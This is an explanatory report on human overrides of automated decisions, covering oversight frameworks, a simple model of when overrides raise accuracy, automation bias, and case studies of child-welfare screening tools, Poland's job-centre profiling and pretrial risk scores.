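# Human override of automated decisions: when corrections change the output and when they do not

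## What an override is and what must go right for it to work

A human override is a person's attempt to change what an automated system has decided, written or begun to do. Caseworkers override risk scores, pilots override flight-control software, and chatbot users override an answer when they tell the program that it has made a mistake. Lawmakers rely on this power, as in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. But the power to override doesn't guarantee a better result, because the person may not use it or may use it on outputs that were right, and sometimes the system carries on as before.

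*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, uses a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an example of real-time oversight. Suppose a hospital's software drafts a report on each head scan, and a radiologist checks the drafts. One draft reports fresh bleeding, but she thinks the bright patch on the scan is a harmless calcium deposit. She can respond in several ways, each of which depends on different things.

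She can delete the sentence and write her own finding. This is a *replacement*, because her decision takes the place of the system's, whose output need not change. Or she can tell the software that there is no bleeding and have it redraft the report. This is a *correction*, because she points out the error and the system must produce the new output itself.

In this report, *semantic redirection* means correcting a system by explaining in words how a request or situation should be understood, and relying on the system to revise its output to fit. For example, the radiologist might tell the software that the patient had brain surgery yesterday, so a little blood is expected, and leave it to determine what else in the report should change. The term has no settled technical meaning. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how language models (programs that generate text) handle mistaken health questions,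 uses "redirection" for a physician's reply that rejects the patient's premise and addresses a different question. Here, the new interpretation comes from the person giving the instructions rather than the person answering.

Finally, the radiologist may press "cancel" when the software is already paging the surgical team. This is a *stop order*, an instruction or mechanism meant to end an action already under way. A switch that cuts the power works whatever the software does, but a typed "stop" that the software must read and act on can fail in the same way as a correction.

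When a replacement fails, it is usually because the person did not make it or made it badly, whereas a correction can fail even if the person does everything right.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight usually classify it by where the person stands. A person *in the loop* is a necessary step in each decision, while a person *on the loop* watches a process that runs without her and may step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference causally and call the first person a gate and the second a switch. The practical test is what happens if the person does nothing. If no report can leave the hospital without a radiologist's signature, she is in the loop, however routinely she signs, and reports are delayed when she leaves her desk. If a report goes out after ten minutes unless she objects, she is on the loop, and a wrong report may go out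 while she is away.

One person can have both roles. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation for each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver intervenes. Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence. The labels also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. One can describe it as a machine with an overseer outside it, or as a single system with a human in the loop.

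Putting a person in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee a real check. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case is in the loop by definition, but Baum and Laux point out that she is not overseeing anything. Manheim and Homewood call this a "veneer" of human oversight on an essentially automated process. Baum and Laux add that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. That is plausible, but they argue it from definitions, and only evidence from actual cases can show how often each arrangement fails.

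### What the overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It defines an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Several later frameworks have taken up this definition.

Causal power is the actual ability to change the system's output or its effects, as distinct from formal permission to do so. How much the overseer needs depends on the job. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as causal power, such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. An override option that is available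 for only a split second is hardly better.

Epistemic access means that the person overseeing the system knows enough about what it is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. The radiologist can do her job without understanding the software's internals if she can read the scan and knows what happens when she edits the draft.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who lacks it because she oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adds that an overseer also lacks self-control when someone is threatening her, since that person then steers what she does.

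An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees an admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use the role to push down highly ranked applicants of colour. Boredom and conflicting duties are probably more common than such extreme cases of bad intent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing such jobs, accepts all four conditions. It suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though designers cannot rule out bad ones.

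Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who lacks causal power over a risk is not responsible for reducing it. If an organisation gives someone a stop button that does not work, it gains no protection and cannot fairly blame that person for failing to stop the system.

The definition is deliberately vague. It requires "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions because a warehouse and an intensive-care ward need different amounts of both, and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A designer can use the list to look for weak points, but not to predict how many errors an overseer will correct.

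### From error to repair

For that, it helps to follow a single wrong output. Someone has to notice the error and act on it. The action then has to take effect, which here means that it makes the output right, and the effect has to persist. Persistence is whether a changed output stays changed in later turns, sessions or runs. Written as conditional probabilities:

P(repaired) = P(noticed) × P(acted on, if noticed) × P(takes effect, if acted on) × P(persists, if it takes effect)

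Each factor covers only the errors that passed the previous step, so the product is exact even if the steps are not independent.

Here is the chain with invented numbers. The system makes 100 errors. People notice 60% of them, which leaves 60. They act on half of those, which leaves 30. The action takes effect in 80% of cases, so 24 outputs become right, and 75% of the changes last. That makes 18 lasting repairs:

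0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.18

No single step looks hopeless, yet 82 of the 100 errors remain. The product also shows which improvements would help most. If the override mechanism were flawless, so that every intervention took effect and lasted, the number of repairs would rise from 18 to only 30. If people acted on every error they noticed, and nothing else changed, it would rise to 36. In practice something else probably would change, because software that draws attention to more errors will also draw attention to more doubtful ones, on which people act less readily.

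The kind of override determines which factors are most likely to make it fail. If a radiologist writes her own finding in a report that she alone signs, the third factor is close to 1 as long as her finding is right, so success depends almost entirely on whether she notices the error and acts. If she asks the software to redraft the report, the third and fourth factors also depend on the software.

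Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Under their preconditions, an overseer can notice an error only if she has the relevant information, picks it out and interprets it correctly. To act, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must not take too much time or effort. Small burdens may matter. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they doubt that they could justify the change. Because oversight is a cycle, the overseer should also check again after she intervenes to see whether the change lasted.

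*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) contains a similar calculation for an automatic checker that flags a language model's wrong chemical claims and gives the model the reference value. The procedure lowers the error rate by the initial error rate times the share of errors caught times the share of those repaired, minus the share of claims that it changes from right to wrong. The paper's point about repair also applies to human correction. If the checker flags an error but supplies no reference value, the model has to repair it unaided, and for an obscure fact that it never learned, the repair rate is near zero, so better detection brings almost no gain in accuracy.

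### Automation bias

The best-known threat to the first two steps is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result, in a review of human factors research. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she signs off on a bleed that the software flagged but that is not there, and an error of omission if she overlooks a real bleed in a scan that the software passed as normal.

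The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Carelessness only partly explains the bias. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on something else. After a long run without bad consequences, people learn to stop checking. The overseer of a more reliable system can therefore be less watchful, and may miss the few errors that remain.

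*Trusting the Tool* also describes the opposite fault, disuse, in which people disregard a system that deserves more trust, often because it has raised too many false alarms. One remedy it reviews, making people decide before they see the recommendation, reduces over-reliance. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone.

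### When overriding raises accuracy

The chain above covers only wrong outputs, but people also override right ones. A *false override* replaces a right output with a wrong one. Even a low rate of false overrides can cancel many repairs, because a decent system produces far more right outputs than wrong ones.

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. Let *t* be the share of wrong outputs that the person overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides. Assume that a wrong output becomes right when she overrides it, which holds automatically if there are only two options, and that a right one becomes wrong. Then, as a share of all decisions, she repairs *e* × *t* and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f*. Accuracy rises when the first is larger than the second, that is, when

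t / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one. Overriding helps only if the person's selectivity is greater than that ratio.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. She corrects 40 of the 100 wrong outputs but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. This happens even though she is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Because the system is right nine times as often as it is wrong, she would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output to improve accuracy.

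The same habits would help a worse system and do more harm to a better one. The numbers in this table are again invented, and *t* and *f* stay at 40% and 5%.

| Outputs wrong at the start | Ratio that t/f must exceed | Repaired per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 100 | 37.5 | 75% | 81.25% |
| 10% | 9 | 40 | 45 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 47.5 | 95% | 92.25% |

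*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for one language model's effect on another's answers. It shows that when 95% of outputs are right, spoiling more than one right output in 19 lowers accuracy even if every wrong one is repaired. Reitich also had models solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with another model's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2 was right 83.8% of the time alone. With Mistral's solutions, it repaired 32 answers but spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral was right 34.6% of the time alone. With Llama's solutions, it repaired 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose to 85.2%. The models' different starting accuracies explain only part of this contrast, because the rates of repair and spoiling also changed when the models swapped roles.

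The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. In the worked example, overriding would still be worthwhile if repairing an error did more than 45/40, or 1.125, times as much good as spoiling a correct decision did harm. The harms of a missed bleed and a needless second scan plainly differ by more than that. The condition also depends on how selectively the overseer overrides, not on how often. If automation bias halved both *t* and *f*, their ratio would stay the same, and the overseer's net benefit or harm would be halved.

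Researchers can estimate such rates for people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) takes cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's recommendation and measures how often she accepts the recommendation when it is right and when it is wrong. Keeping her own answer is in effect a good override if the recommendation is wrong and a false override if it is right. These rates cover only disagreements, so they are not quite *t* and *f*, which cover all outputs.

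One safeguard is to require stronger grounds before overriding. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on language models with 150 competition-mathematics questions. They took a model's most frequent answer out of 16 as the default, and replaced it only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When those attempts were programs that the model wrote and the researchers ran, a threshold of five gave 2.81 repairs and 0.67 spoiled answers per 100 cases. A threshold of six gave 2.59 repairs and no spoiled answers, a clear improvement in the balance. Repairs fell far more sharply when the further attempts came from a second, more accurate model, from 9.04 per 100 at a threshold of five to 0.52 at eight. Ma and Zhang also compared these pairings with the more accurate model on its own, and did not establish that the pairings did better.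 Similarly, a human overseer who improves on a poor system may still do worse than she would if she decided without it.

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measured overrides made by a program rather than a person. A language model judged 600 questions about organisational policy, such as whether something was not allowed or needed human review. A rule-based controller then examined the relevant policy statements and could change the model's decision. It changed 401 decisions. Of these changes, 181 corrected a wrong decision, 137 made a right one wrong, and 83 replaced one wrong decision with another. The net gain was 44 correct decisions, which raised accuracy from 53.8% to 61.2%.

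Those figures imply that the model had been right on about 323 questions and wrong on about 277. The controller changed about 95% of the wrong decisions but corrected only 65% of them, and it also changed 42% of the right ones. This crude approach still raised accuracy because the model was wrong nearly half the time. There were about 1.2 right decisions for every wrong one, and the controller corrected wrong decisions at about 1.5 times the rate at which it changed right ones. With the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would drop to about 58%.

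Even the gain of 44 comes from one part of the test. In a quarter of the questions, the model had to detect conflicts between policies, and the reference answer to all 150 was "needs review". The controller's rules strongly favour that answer in such cases, and accuracy on these questions rose from 40.7% to 100%. On the other 450, it fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The researchers had also used the 600 questions while developing the system, and a single expert had set the reference answers, so the result on new questions could well be worse. They recommend using the controller only where a policy can be turned into a precise rule.

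## Welfare officials and risk scores: Allegheny County and Poland

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and clerks in Poland's job centres could both replace an automated assessment with their own decision. The Allegheny workers often departed from a computed risk score, and did so more often when a fault had made the score wrong. The Polish clerks, by contrast, reportedly changed fewer than one in 100 of the profiles that a computer assigned to unemployed people.

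### How the score reaches a call worker

When someone phones Allegheny's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which sends a social worker to investigate, or screen it out. She has the caller's account and can search official records on the family, including earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. These records contain hundreds of items, so they are hard to use systematically. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses them into one number.

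The tool computes that number from two statistical models, as described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). One model estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home, and the other estimates how likely the child is to be reported again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. It gives no reasons, so a worker who sees a 17 can't tell from the number alone which child or which risk produced it.

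If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". The label is misleading, because the worker can still screen out the report if a supervisor approves. Below that threshold, the worker can depart from the score without approval. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, whatever the score.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

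A software fault showed call workers some false scores, something researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw. The two were usually the same or close. Where they differed, the researchers could check which one the worker's decision matched better.

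The researchers used records from January 2015 to December 2017, which cover the 19 months before the county introduced the tool and the 17 months after. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation and cases without a score. That left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 entries for individual children.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different cases. Among cases whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%.

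Workers did not always follow the label, though. They screened in 66% of the cases that carried it and overrode it in the other 34%. When the label appeared only because the score was wrong, they overrode it in 43% of cases. The 34% includes these wrongly labelled cases, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat lower. Even so, the workers were not very selective about which labels they overrode.

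Workers were better at spotting displayed scores that were too low than ones that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, against about 30% of the rest. Later decisions suggest that these were good choices. After investigators visited, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underscored group, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Outside the highest range, workers screened in overscored cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

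In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still point to the wrong decision. For example, a family with a long record may score 19 even though the latest caller describes nothing that amounts to abuse or neglect. A worker who screens out that report has not made a false override. Putting the 43% and 34% into the break-even condition for overrides therefore would not show that the workers made decisions worse.

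It is also unclear what the workers noticed. A worker who ignored the score and read the family's records herself would tend to agree with the correct score, because it is based on the same records. The study cannot distinguish her from a colleague who saw a 12, thought it looked too low and checked. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind the score, which implies that they had not. Their overrides corrected individual decisions but did not repair the tool, so the next family could still get a faulty score.

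De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for the workers' success. The workers could still hear the allegation and open the records, where the family history was correct even when the tool had misread it. They also had experience of screening reports without a score. New recruits would lack that experience, and the study does not show whether they would do as well. It may also have helped that the screen did not explain the score, since a neat summary of the inputs could have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

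### Did the workers' decisions reduce racial disparities?

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with what the tool would have decided alone. After they published their results, the county sent them a corrected dataset, and they repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng et al., 2022). In the hypothetical case where the tool decides alone, the county investigates every child rated as high-risk, which is 58% of the total. The table gives the corrected results.

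| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The gap was 10.8 points smaller under the workers than it would have been under the tool alone. Part of that could be because the workers investigated fewer children, but the relative difference shrank as well. Under the tool alone, Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation, compared with 16% under the workers. However, the first row shows that the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so the workers seem to have prevented the tool from widening an existing disparity but did little to narrow it.

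It is unclear whether the workers also made more accurate decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were right for 50.4% and the tool for 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. They also doubt this measure of accuracy because it judges decisions by the outcomes that the tool predicts, such as removal from home. An investigation can itself cause such outcomes, and the workers were not trying to predict them.

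### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether children are better off when officials have a score that they may disregard. The study took place in one of Colorado's largest counties, where a similar tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with the agency, and the tool does not use the new allegation. Teams of about five social workers hear the allegation, look up the score and talk until they agree on whether to investigate.

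From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children, and each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The teams were free to ignore the score. Their notes show they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that tend to accompany maltreatment, such as those for injuries and drug exposure, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046, meaning that if the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 5% of trials). Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower, or about 0.03 fewer per child, but this estimate is less certain (p = 0.068). The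 researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. The result is encouraging, but it should be repeated elsewhere before anyone relies on its size.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool. Either way, they were not much more likely to investigate a high-scoring child than a low-scoring one. One possible reason is that the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children during the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

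With the tool, the teams got better at choosing cases on other grounds. Children whom they screened out with its help later suffered 0.06 standard deviations less harm than those whom they screened out without it, although this estimate was only marginally significant. Among the children they investigated, the share with an injury rose by five percentage points from a base of 6%. In their notes, the teams mentioned siblings and custody more often, and they more often distinguished new events from old ones. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved the teams some of the effort of piecing together a family's past, so they could think more about the current allegation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

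The tool may also have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. Without it, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score, whereas the rates were comparable when they used the tool. But the sample contained only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the true effect could be very different.

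The trial is good evidence about the effect of giving a score to people who keep their discretion. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the discretion itself, because there was no group of children for whom the tool decided alone, which would have been neither lawful nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone, but that comparison depends on modelling rather than random assignment.

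A working paper, *Routinized Deference* (2025), reaches a much less favourable conclusion about such tools. It uses national child-protection data from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms. The number of investigations did not rise, but the share in which investigators confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to workers under time pressure, who default to the algorithm and stop analysing cases for themselves. Falling confirmation rates are only indirect evidence of this, since they don't show whether any given worker followed a score. In Allegheny, by contrast, the share of investigations that led to services rose from 18% to 21%. But agencies that agree to a close study of their tools may be better run than most, and the national pattern is a reason not to generalise from two counties.

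### Poland's three profiles

Poland introduced its system in 2014, as part of a reform of almost 350 local job centres that did not have enough money to help everyone who registered. The questionnaire had been tested the year before on almost 6,000 unemployed people in 24 offices, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (2020), an article in a Polish social-work journal.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, describes how the computer used 24 pieces of information to profile each person. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. The rest came from an interview in which the clerk could only choose answers from lists. For example, a person asked about the main obstacle to returning to work might describe a sick parent, a lost driving licence and a bus route that no longer ran, but the clerk had to pick one of 22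 options. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), and the total determined the person's profile.

The profile determined what help the person could apply for. Profile I was for people who would probably find work quickly and needed little more than a training voucher or similar help. Profile II was for people who lacked skills or education but seemed likely to benefit from support. They could apply for the widest range of programmes. Profile III was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. In theory they could apply for some help, but job centres offered them little. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people were in Profile I, 65% in Profile II and 33% in Profile III.

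The statute, as the Polish Constitutional Tribunal quotes it, made the labour office responsible for setting the profile. The clerk formally had the authority to accept or refuse the computer's result. Her check mattered more because the new law gave unemployed people no right to challenge the result or demand that a human reconsider it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a digital-rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people, called for a right of appeal.

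AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks overrode the result in "just under 1 in 100 cases". It attributes the figure to "early statistics" without giving the period or the number of profiles, so the rate may have been different in later years. It also reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider each decision in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The ministry presented the profile as advice, with the final decision left to staff, but it also wanted decisions to be more uniform across the country.

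In many offices, the computer's profile of an unemployed person was in effect final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. Some staff adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted.

Outside pressure ended the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination, partly because the rules scored women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch (GISWatch gives the 44% as a share of staff). The Polish Commissioner for Human Rights (2016) challenged the rules before the Constitutional Tribunal, relying partly on the constitution's protection of private life and personal data. In 2018 the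 Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in the statute which data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or the clerks' checks effective. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Why the clerks departed so rarely

Part of the contrast comes from differences in the workers' tasks. An Allegheny worker had to make a decision on every report and could consider the score while making it. A Polish clerk received a finished result and could complete the task by accepting it. The published rates also cover different groups, since Allegheny's 34% refers only to families with the "mandatory" label, while the Polish figure covers everyone with a profile. The rates therefore don't show that Allegheny's workers were more than 30 times as independent.

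Lack of time probably contributed to the clerks' behaviour. But the Colorado teams were also busy, and they used the score critically even though most of their discussions took less than 15 minutes. The difference may be that the Colorado teams had a meeting set aside for this judgement, while a Polish clerk who wanted to reconsider a profile had to find the time herself.

The cases differ more clearly in how much officials knew independently of the computer. In both American counties, officials heard an allegation that the score did not include, which gave them an obvious reason to disagree with the score. The Polish clerk supplied much of the computer's information herself during the interview. She still knew more than the form could hold, since she had met the person and heard the full answer, but the procedure included no step for comparing that knowledge with the result. Experience of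 working without the tool, which De-Arteaga and colleagues consider important in Allegheny, explains the difference less well, because Polish job centres existed before 2014 and many of the clerks covered by the "early statistics" had presumably worked without profiles too.

The need to justify an override cannot explain much by itself. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a "mandatory" case, and they got it for a third of such cases. The timing of the supervisor's involvement may matter. In Allegheny the supervisor approved the decision beforehand and so shared responsibility for it, and in Colorado at least one supervisor sat on each team. The Polish clerk decided alone and worried about what a supervisor might say afterwards. If timing does matter, requiring approval could sometimes make overrides easier, because the official would not bear the blame alone,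 but none of the studies tested this.

Fear of blame also has different effects in the two settings. It was safer for a Polish clerk to accept the computer's result, because she would be held responsible for a change. A call worker who screens out a child who is later badly hurt may be blamed even if the score was low. If so, call workers should correct low scores more readily than high ones, and in Allegheny they mostly did. They screened in about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores.

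These explanations overlap, and comparing two countries that differ so much cannot show how much each one contributes. In *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish clerks, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research has paid too much attention to the mental limits that make people over-rely on machines. She identifies four other influences on the clerks' oversight: public policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology. The reported reasons fit this view better than they fit automation bias, because a clerk who suspects that a profile is wrong but expects trouble if she changes it has noticed the error and fails only to act on it.

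### What an override rate can and cannot show

It is tempting to treat the Polish figure as proof that the clerks' oversight failed. But clerks would also make very few changes if the profiles were nearly always right. With *e*, *t* and *f* as in the break-even condition (the share of outputs that are wrong, and the shares of wrong and right ones that people override), the overall override rate *r* is

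r = e × t + (1 − e) × f

This single equation has three unknowns, so very different situations can produce the same rate. In each invented example below, clerks handle 10,000 profiles and change 90 of them.

| Wrong profiles | Wrong profiles changed | Right profiles changed | Override rate | Share of errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 5 | 0.9% | 85% |
| 100 | 5 | 85 | 0.9% | 5% |
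| 2,000 | 80 | 10 | 0.9% | 4% |

The first office has an accurate system and excellent clerks. The second has an equally accurate system, but its clerks mostly replace good results with worse ones. The third has a bad system, and its clerks rarely correct the results.

A low rate is informative when there is separate evidence of how often the system is wrong. Since *e* × *t* can't be larger than *r*, the share of errors that people act on is at most *r*/*e*. If 20% of profiles were wrong and clerks changed 0.9% of all profiles, they acted on at most 4.5% of the errors, even if every profile they changed was wrong.

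For Poland, neither AlgorithmWatch nor GISWatch gives an error rate, and it is hard to say what a "right" profile would have been, so the case against the clerks' oversight depends on other evidence. So many job centres found profiling useless that it is hard to believe staff accepted 99% of the results because they agreed with them. Staff also reportedly lacked time and feared their supervisors, which may have discouraged them from changing results. It is therefore likely that many doubtful profiles went through unchanged, but the evidence does not show how many.

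The recorded rate can also miss overrides. If a clerk wanted someone in profile II and chose the interview answers to match, the computer would assign that profile, she would accept it, and the log would show agreement.

Frequent departures from the score are no easier to interpret. The tool changed which children the Colorado teams chose to investigate, apparently for the better, but this was clear only from a comparison with households whose scores stayed hidden. The teams investigated low-scoring children about as often as high-scoring ones, so a count of their disagreements with the score would have suggested that they were ignoring it.

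## Judges who depart from pretrial risk scores

American judges often override recommendations based on risk scores when deciding whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail. Their overrides always take effect because the judge's order determines what happens to the defendant. It is harder to tell whether judges override the right recommendations.

### From score to recommendation

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if the judge releases them before trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not their race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and flags some defendants as a risk for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation that the judge either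 require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or accept a "signature bond", which requires no deposit.

The score ranks people by risk, but the recommendation also depends on the cutoff officials choose. A judge may therefore override a recommendation because she thinks the score is wrong for this defendant, or because she would set a different cutoff for everyone.

Researchers also differ on what counts as an override. In the Dane County study, a judge who requires cash bail against the recommendation has overridden it, even if the defendant pays and is released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead defines overrides by whether the defendant was released. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge sets bail, the paper counts an override only when the defendant stays in jail.

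### The selective-labels problem

Suppose a judge jails a man whom the score rated as low-risk. If he would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, she made a mistake, but nobody will find out because he was in jail. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The court does learn how it turned out when a judge releases someone against the recommendation.

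Testing the algorithm only on defendants whom judges released can make it look better than it is. Judges may have jailed some people for good reasons that the score missed, and the released defendants would then be safer than jailed defendants with the same score. For the same reason, court records alone cannot supply the rates that the break-even condition requires. The lack of outcomes for jailed defendants presumably also makes it harder for judges to learn, since they may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but never about a jailed one who would not have.

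### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges receive a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. A 6 for new arrests produces a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases. The report also lists everything that went into the scores, along with facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is by video and usually lasts less than five minutes.

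The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain, 12% of the recommendations to release, and 18% of all recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues evaluated these overrides using each judge's misconduct rate, the share of the defendants she released who missed court or were arrested again. They compared it with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient but follows the algorithm's ranking would match its rate exactly, so the comparison measures how well she chooses whom to release, not how many people she releases.

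The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They relied on the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. Since they see the same mix of people as their colleagues, their results show how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' release and misconduct rates for the group and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

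The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. On average, the defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, with a larger standard error of 14 points.

The judges seem to have done worse than chance, jailing defendants who were safer on average than those they released. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

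That conclusion is fragile, though, because the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7%, the rate for the jailed defendants would be about 15%, and the judges would have done about as well as chance. The comparison with the algorithm is firmer, because the 2.4-point gap is almost five times its standard error. Even so, the algorithm's rate would have been roughly 13.5%, little more than a point below the rate from releasing people at random.

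### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck does not fully explain the differences between judges, because their results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second (correlation 0.64).

No single judge's result was precise enough to rely on, so Angelova and colleagues compared two groups. They called judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and called everyone else "high-skill". The high-skill group may therefore include some judges who did worse than the algorithm, but its misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's.

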